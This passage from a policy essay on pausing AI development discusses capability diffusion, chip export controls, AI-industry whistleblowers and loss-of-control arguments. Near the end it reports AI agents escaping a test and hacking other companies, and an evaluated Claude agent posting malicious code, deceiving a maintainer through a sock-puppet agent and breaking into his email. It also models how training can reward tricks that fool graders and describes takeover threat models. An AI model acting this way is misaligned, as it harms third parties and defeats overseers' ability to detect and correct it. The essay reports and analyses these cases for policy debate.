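Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how it will perform elsewhere. A campaign can reasonably plan on a lag of four to ten months. The lag is not clearly shrinking, because although AISI measured a shorter lag for hacking than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025, Epoch AI's overall figure had been only about three months in October 2025.

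Even a few months matter to people defending computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

The lag between countries is similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two lags overlap because most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

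### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Even a developer who copies nothing can reach an old capability more cheaply each year, because training methods and data improve. Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today and the amount falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it will take:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ rᵗ

The time it takes to fall tenfold is therefore:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

If r is 3, this is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A task that took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 10²⁵.

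Until recently, a common estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to that, including Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, which shortens the 2.1 years to one year. The author puts 80 per cent probability on a range from twofold to fiftyfold, and says the answer might change from day to day.

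The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. The forbidden training run from the previous section needed about 32,000 chips for 90 days. The last column gives the number of chips needed to produce an equally capable model two years later, assuming that chips get no faster.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 8,000 |
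| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 320 |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 13 |

Some estimates are higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that the least compute any model had used to reach a given score fell 60-fold or 16-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. MIRI wants a halt to work on superintelligence, and fast progress makes a halt more urgent. But the paper's measure is the right one for this purpose, because it tracks how much compute a latecomer needs to match what others have already done.

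There are good reasons not to extrapolate these rates many years ahead. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including data made by stronger models, so a latecomer needs access to those models or to data from them. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, replacing an older type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer with 13 chips would miss many of the gains measured on large clusters.

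Still, the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold is already dated, because a model below it can be more capable than one above it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over half of it. Yet Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, while the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.

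Computing power is also becoming more plentiful. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer with a hundredth of the computing power that a capability requires today would have enough in about 17 months if its supply grew 2.5-fold a year and the requirement fell tenfold a year. If the requirement fell threefold a year, it would take about 27 months.

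### Chips compared with fissile material

A government that can't stop methods and weights from spreading can still try to withhold chips. A few companies dominate the supply chain, which makes this easier. Horowitz and Kahn describe how TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Nvidia dominates chip design. In this respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine.

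In other respects, chips are harder to control than nuclear material. They are easier to smuggle across borders because they give off no radiation, and smugglers can find sellers more easily because ordinary businesses buy chips by the thousand. Horowitz and Kahn cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. People can also use a chip from another continent, which is impossible with plutonium.

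Chips also go out of date. A country that can't buy new ones will fall behind at the frontier, however many old ones it has smuggled in, because its rivals keep adding faster ones. But each year it will be easier to use the old chips to train a model with any given capability. Chip controls are therefore much better at keeping a country away from the frontier than at keeping it from gaining a particular dangerous capability. Controls on fissile material can keep a country from building a bomb because the amount a bomb needs has hardly changed.

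Horowitz and Kahn think that chip controls give the countries imposing them time before their competitors catch up, and that the important question is how to use that time. Controls also encourage the excluded country to make its own chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought that China was unlikely to narrow the gap in computing power much over the next two or three years, but Epoch was much less sure about the longer run. If this forecast is right, chips will give American negotiators the most leverage in the next few years.

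### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could get around controls on buying Nvidia chips by renting them in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule to stop this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants remote access to face the same kind of restrictions as physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This also applies if the data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for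 sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many American companies operating in these countries are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of what the regulations call total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them. That is strict today, since the 90-day run in the earlier example needed 42 times as many chips of roughly that speed. But if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, then in about 20 months 760 chips will be enough to train an equally capable model.

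The first reports suggest that the rule could slow Chinese companies without stopping them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This forecast came from unnamed sources a week after the rule took effect. American companies were also making distillation harder at the time, so it may be difficult to tell later which measure caused a delay.

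The same rule formally removed an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The government can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Claude Fable 5, but its permanent controls are on chips.

The rule could help or hurt the campaign for a pause. It is meant to protect the American lead, and a government could use a longer lead to slow down safely or simply to stay ahead. China may become less willing to negotiate, because the rule, like the Baruch Plan, would keep the weaker side behind. One study in Hatz's review proposes "Chips for Peace", in which countries that regulate frontier AI at home share its benefits and jointly withhold chips from those that refuse to join. Under these terms, China would have more reason to accept controls, since it could get the chips by joining.

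### What one developer's restraint buys

If a single American company stopped, its American competitors would pass it almost at once and take over some of its less welcome users. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cracking down on distillation, and The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have switched to Google's models. Constantin (2026) says in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot has switched to Google's and Meta's.

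AI companies could work together to reduce distillation without giving up any sales they want. Campaigners could ask all of them to meet a common standard for detecting and blocking it, and a company would find it awkward to refuse. However, the easiest way for companies to prevent distillation is to reserve their best models for selected customers, which would leave outsiders knowing less about what those models can do.

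If every American company paused frontier AI development and nobody else did, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about seven months, judging by the average lag. But the pause may delay the next generation of AI by longer than the seven months often assumed, because Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying American methods and distilling American models. Epoch AI notes that neither helps a company to overtake the frontier. Once they caught up, Chinese companies would have to make the next discoveries themselves, with much less computing power. Nobody knows how much longer this would take, and a government that fears being overtaken will not want to test it with a pause.

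### Whether to wait for a treaty

A treaty meant to contain today's abilities would come too late if it took five years. Even if the compute needed to match them fell only threefold a year, it would fall 243-fold in that time, and about 130 chips could do the work of 32,000. At tenfold a year, a single chip would be enough, though that result is hard to believe and suggests that such a rate can't last.

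A treaty can still limit abilities that nobody has yet, or that only the largest developers can reach when it takes effect. For abilities that have already spread, people will have to rely on defences such as faster software updates and better screening for disease. Campaigners and critics like Narayanan and Kapoor, who want society to cope better with AI's failures, can agree on the need for these defences.

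The halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958 needed no treaty and lasted almost three years. The United States and China could likewise announce parallel limits on their largest training runs, which would take far less time than ratifying a treaty. These limits would be fragile, because either side could drop them in a day. But three years without larger models would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the danger is close, and negotiators could use the time to write a more permanent agreement.

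### Keeping the rules up to date

A law that sets a fixed threshold for training compute will need frequent changes. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More models will therefore cross the threshold, and companies will complain that it covers ordinary products and ask lawmakers to raise it. But models below the threshold will also become more capable, which is a reason to lower it.

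A legislature could write automatic reductions in the threshold into the law. The threshold would have to halve about every three and a half months to keep up with a tenfold yearly fall, but only every seven and a half months to keep up with a threefold one. Nobody knows the true rate well enough to set such a schedule years ahead. A safer law would have a regulator test new models every six months and reset the threshold based on the results. The law could also lower the threshold by a set amount if the regulator missed its deadline, so that opponents gained nothing from delay.

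Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing controls on computing regularly and leaving small-scale users alone. These recommendations will conflict in time. If a dangerous ability eventually needs only a few hundred chips, a threshold low enough to cover it will also cover universities and medium-sized companies. A compute threshold therefore works only temporarily for any particular ability, and its supporters should say so before their opponents do.

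When a technology's spread can't be stopped, Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what countries do with it. Their example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres rather than types of ship and so did not become obsolete when the ships changed. An AI version might require countries to warn each other about dangerous incidents and the start of large training runs. Rules like these last longer, but they bind only governments and companies that can be held to them, so they would not stop a criminal who had downloaded an open-weight model.

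### Why the frontier still matters

Limits on the leading companies can still be useful when capabilities spread quickly, because other developers can't copy a capability until someone has built it. On AISI's hacking tests, the most capable models have always been closed ones, and two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, account for some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. If the worst dangers also appear first in the largest developers' models, slowing a handful of companies will postpone those dangers for everyone. These companies are also easier to find than their imitators. At the end of 2025, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

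This argument is strongest for loss of control, where one system could cause a catastrophe and it would matter little how many people could copy it six months later. It is weaker for crimes that need many users or that need only a modest model. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and a limit on the largest training runs would not cover them.

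AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from open ones. If the leading companies slow down and the followers don't, defenders will have less of a head start, even though attackers won't get those abilities any sooner. Campaigners who ask the leading companies to slow down should therefore also ask them to give defenders early access to each new model, and ask governments to apply the same limits to anyone who trains an open-weight model as capable as the leaders'.

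## Choosing who gives the warning

Many of the people who best understand the leading AI models work for the companies that build them, so warnings about those models often come from current employees. Many of the atomic scientists had left the project that built the bomb, or were about to, when they warned the public about it. Campaigners have to decide how much to rely on AI companies' staff and when another speaker would be more useful.

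### What the atomic scientists won

By the autumn of 1945 the bomb had destroyed two cities, and nobody doubted that it worked. Many of the scientists who built it were returning to universities, which had no commercial stake in it. Meyer thinks the scientists' head start in understanding the danger was critical. In November Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the Manhattan Project, published an urgent appeal in *Science* for the public to get involved.

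The scientists' first fight was over who would run atomic energy at home. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let military officers lead the new atomic agency. People who broke the agency's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for years. Oppenheimer and some other senior advisers supported the bill, but younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. They went to Washington to brief congressmen and reporters, and combined their local groups into what became the Federation of American Scientists. The bill stalled, and on 1 August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act instead. It put five civilians in charge, and the Army handed over its plants the following January.

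The scientists did much worse on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress in February 1946, and the act made nearly all information about nuclear weapons secret unless the new commission released it. Anyone who passed it on to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The civilian commissioners also kept making bombs. The scientists had changed who managed the arsenal, but it took later campaigns to limit its size.

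### How free the atomic scientists were

During the war the scientists could warn only their superiors. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan had been told the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima. The Army then classified the petition, which stopped Szilard from publishing it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but he had to keep his reasons from his colleagues.

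The Army made the later campaign easier by releasing the Smyth Report six days after Hiroshima. The report was an official account of the project, and it also showed scientists which facts they could discuss. Employees of AI companies have no guide as clear, so they often have to guess what their company would treat as a secret.

Scientists who kept advising the government could still lose their influence on policy. In 1949 Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that the scientists had fought for, took away his security clearance after a hearing on his past communist associations and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. He kept his job at a research institute in Princeton but lost his influence on policy. The government voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

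### What AI employees risk

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, so a researcher who damages the company may lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to either sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. They objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the risks they saw.

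Researchers also depend on their employer for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the next year and said the team had struggled to get enough. Leaving doesn't solve this problem, because a university can rarely afford large experiments and can't study a model that its developer hasn't released. What an AI researcher knows about the company's best model will also probably be out of date within months of resigning, whereas a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1945 still knew in 1949 how a bomb worked.

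Employers can also influence what staff publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. In a parting message quoted by TechBriefly (2026), he described a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and serving as "an informal promotional entity". Both complaints come from people who chose to leave, and contented staff had less reason to speak up. But if the complaints are fair, what the public hears from inside the companies will lean towards reassurance.

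### The July letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures by that evening, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

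Most of their colleagues didn't sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a rough count based on company sizes estimated from LinkedIn. In that count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The organisers seem to have focused on senior people, so these shares are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

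The request was narrow. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to. The Decoder noted that the signers disagreed with each other. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another signer from OpenAI opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

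Mowshowitz considers the wording masterful because people could sign it without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He compared them to engineers who know a bridge may collapse but begin their joint statement by saying it could greatly improve commutes.

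Both are right about the effect of the wording. The letter is good evidence that many senior people in the industry expect AI research to speed up and are worried about it. Campaigners who cite it as support for a pause misrepresent it, and any signer can correct them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it was hardly defiant, but 267 of the first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid reporters, and others may have doubted that their employer's approval would last.

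### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, was one of the people who signed under their own names. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned on the social network X and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

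Coxon's warning was mostly about what people in the industry believed and how competition affected them. He did not reveal a secret document or accuse anyone of breaking a rule. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he expected it to happen because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

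Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger had decided to stay and Coxon to leave, so it is hard to attribute their agreement to either one's career.

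Over the next three weeks, the executives called for a slowdown, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Congress passed no AI safety legislation. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), doubted that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. In New York, the speaker of the City Council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October while members considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

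Coxon wasn't responsible for all of this. In July OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman soon said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). AI companies also disclosed new incidents in September. Coxon probably made it much harder for executives and politicians to avoid the subject but had little effect on what they agreed to. Knopf found the same pattern in the nuclear protests.

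### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied firing them for speaking out. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak's managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

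Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

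Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because the evidence is in private messages and company files. But employees at every AI company now know that they may lose their jobs over a conversation with an outside safety researcher. The three dismissed employees said that the way OpenAI had described their dismissals was already discouraging colleagues from speaking freely.

### What whistleblower law covers

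Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this is little use to an AI researcher, because the risks that most worry researchers often involve nothing illegal. It is also hard to prove why a company fired someone. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and almost nobody can check who is right. Congress was still considering proposals for an AI whistleblower law in August.

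California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes further. Since January 2026, it has protected some employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. But the law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and they have to report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Coxon worked on pretraining and posted on X, so he would have met neither condition. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, which again leaves out dangers that break no rule.

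Campaigners could ask for a law that protects anyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger in good faith, whether or not the danger involves breaking a law. It should also cover conversations with outside evaluators invited by the company. People who oppose a pause could support such a law too, since it would help them find out whether the fears are exaggerated.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

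Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings are advertisements, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Coxon had expected this accusation and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Others see the warnings as a bid for rules that would keep out competitors, as David Sacks did when the executives called for a slowdown. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September Trump dismissed the warnings as fearmongering.

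One way to test the charge is to look at what each speaker lost and kept.

| Speaker | Cost of speaking | What the speaker kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Risked nearly $2 million in shares | OpenAI backed down |
| Signers of the July letter | Little, as OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Jobs and shares |
| Coxon | His job and all his Anthropic shares | OpenAI shares and a huge audience |
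| Hubinger | Nothing publicly known | A senior job at Anthropic |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Their jobs, though OpenAI denies the link | Public attention |

The charge doesn't fit Coxon well. Mills reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have started to receive his shares after six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just told 100 million people that OpenAI was irresponsible. Hubinger gave up nothing, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to advertise that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

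The July letter is harder to judge because its signers gave up so little by signing it, and regulatory capture could raise the value of their shares. But they asked for research and international coordination, not licences, so there was no rule yet for anyone to exploit.

A sacrifice can show only that speakers believe what they say. People who already fear AI are more likely to take safety jobs, where they mostly talk to others who share the fear and respect them for voicing it. A thousand signatures from such a group are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements. Those who expect AI to remain under human control can accept that Coxon was sincere and still think he was wrong.

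Other critics accept the danger and accuse the companies of ignoring their own warnings. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's organisers said that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also criticised its decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if others did not. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some were safety researchers and others wanted faster AI development. The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

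Most of these signers didn't need Anthropic's permission to speak, and the timing was good because investors were about to decide what the company was worth. But people who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop could agree only that Anthropic was inconsistent, so the statement does little to help a campaign argue for any particular rule. Outsiders can also have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a token salary.

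### Why a campaign still needs insiders

Insiders can know things that outsiders can't find out. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The warning was specific and proved correct, so it was better evidence that the employees understood the danger than any estimate of the chance of extinction could be. But it was useless to the public at the time because it stayed inside the company.

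Employees also have bargaining power, especially when they act across companies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies then urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so these employees, unlike the signers of the July letter, were arguing against their employers' immediate interest.

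### What outside evaluators can see

Evaluators such as METR try to combine an employee's access with an outsider's freedom. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

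METR has already contradicted a company that gave it inside access. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of facts they can't see, much as Congress once had to trust the atomic scientists.

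METR needs an AI company's permission to do its work, whereas a bank examiner has legal powers. The company could withdraw that permission after a damaging report, which gives an evaluator that wants to keep its access a reason to soften its criticism. Campaigners should therefore press for a law that gives qualified evaluators a right of access and protects company employees who talk to them.

### Whom the public trusts

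Scientists are still among the most trusted messengers in the United States. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 76 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The figure was 88 per cent among Democrats and 66 per cent among Republicans. Trust in businesses is far lower. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, 31 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21 per cent in 2023.

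*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a smaller gap for AI developers. In its 2018 survey, half of Americans had confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 44 per cent had confidence in technology companies. A scientist at an AI company belongs to both groups, and none of these surveys shows which group people have in mind when they hear a warning from such a scientist.

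Clergy no longer have the standing they had in the 1980s. Gallup found in late 2024 that 30 per cent of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, compared with 76 per cent for nurses. But a priest or imam speaks every week to people who chose to come, and a national average is a poor measure of how much those people trust that person. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, which brought the freeze campaign to parishes that physicists were unlikely to visit. According to the Center for AI Safety, religious leaders have signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, as have five Nobel laureates.

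| Messenger | Access to evidence | Independence | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Unreleased models and internal tests | Low, as the company can fire them | Uncertain |
| Former employees | Good at first, then out of date | Better, but many keep shares | Uncertain |
| Academics | Published work and released models | Usually high, though some take company money | High for scientists |
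| Evaluators such as METR | Good where a company allows it | Moderate, as companies can limit access | Few people know them |
| Clergy | None of their own | High | Low on average, often high in their own congregation |
| Affected workers | Their own experience | High, with a stake in the outcome | Depends on the job, very high for nurses |

People may trust a profession without being persuaded by its members about AI. A campaign could test this cheaply by showing several groups the same warning, attributed to a different named speaker for each group, and asking people whether they support a specific limit on AI.

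The best speaker also depends on the claim. Only an insider or an evaluator can credibly describe what happened in a company's tests. An academic is better placed to say whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A nurse can explain what happens when a hospital's AI system makes a mistake, but she has no special knowledge of superintelligence, and a campaign that asks her to predict it will waste people's trust in her. A bishop or a union leader has as much right as a chief scientist to be heard on whether the public should accept a given risk, because that is not a technical question.

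Insiders who are considering speaking out need help beforehand. A campaign can introduce them to reporters, find them work and pay for a lawyer to read their contract. It should ask them to separate what they saw from what they fear, and to disclose any shares they still hold. Reporters will find out about the shares anyway, and keeping quiet about them looks much worse.

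## Explaining a danger that comes from the system itself

People who warn about AI have more to explain than the atomic scientists did. A nuclear weapon kills when people use it or mishandle it, and every audience already knows that leaders start wars and soldiers make mistakes. Some of AI's dangers fit this pattern, such as a terrorist getting a nerve gas recipe from a chatbot. But to take loss of control seriously, listeners also have to accept that an AI system could pursue goals nobody chose.

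Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" in his article for RUSI. It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, and he expects superintelligence to do all three. Browne also recalls that before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. AI researchers have no equation that predicts what a trained model will try to do, so they can't prove the danger or rule it out this way. They have to reason from how training works and what models have done so far.

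### From high scores to loss of control

Developers shape a model's aims through training rather than writing them into its code. In reinforcement learning, they let the model attempt a task many times, score the results, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Paul Christiano helped invent the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton now call this method a "temporary band-aid, not a cure" because it rewards high scores rather than real help.

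A high score and real help can come apart. Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program and gives it a point if the program passes some tests. The model can do the repair, or it can find a trick that passes the tests without repairing anything. Let h be the chance that honest work passes, g the chance that a trick would pass if nobody noticed it, and d the chance that the grader notices. Training will favour the trick when:

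g(1 − d) > h

As an example with invented numbers, suppose g is 0.9. On an easy task where h is also 0.9, honest work does at least as well as the trick, however careless the grader is. On a hard task where h is 0.2, the trick does better unless the grader notices more than 78 per cent of tricks (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.9).

Greater ability has opposing effects. A better model succeeds more often by honest work, which raises h. But it can also find tricks its graders are less likely to spot, which lowers d, and companies keep giving it harder tasks, which lowers h again. People who fear loss of control expect the graders to fall behind. Hinton compares them to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. Such an adult might behave perfectly while the child was watching, so good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence of good aims.

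Christiano illustrated the problem with a recent evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done. It created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change, and it broke into the maintainer's email.

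The rest of the argument goes beyond anything that has happened. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more computing power and nobody able to interrupt, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have a reason to seek both. Companies are also handing more of their AI research to AI, which could make models improve faster than people can check them. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

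### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, began three public lectures in Toronto. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

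He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path.

AI researchers as a group have given much lower figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. But the survey is old, and Christiano says the past three to six months have alarmed people who follow the field closely.

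### What a sceptic can reply

An older essay in Flux argued that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could form hostile intent or evade every attempt to contain it. That argument is much less convincing now, because developers also train models to complete long tasks, and the Claude agent got around a person who was trying to stop it.

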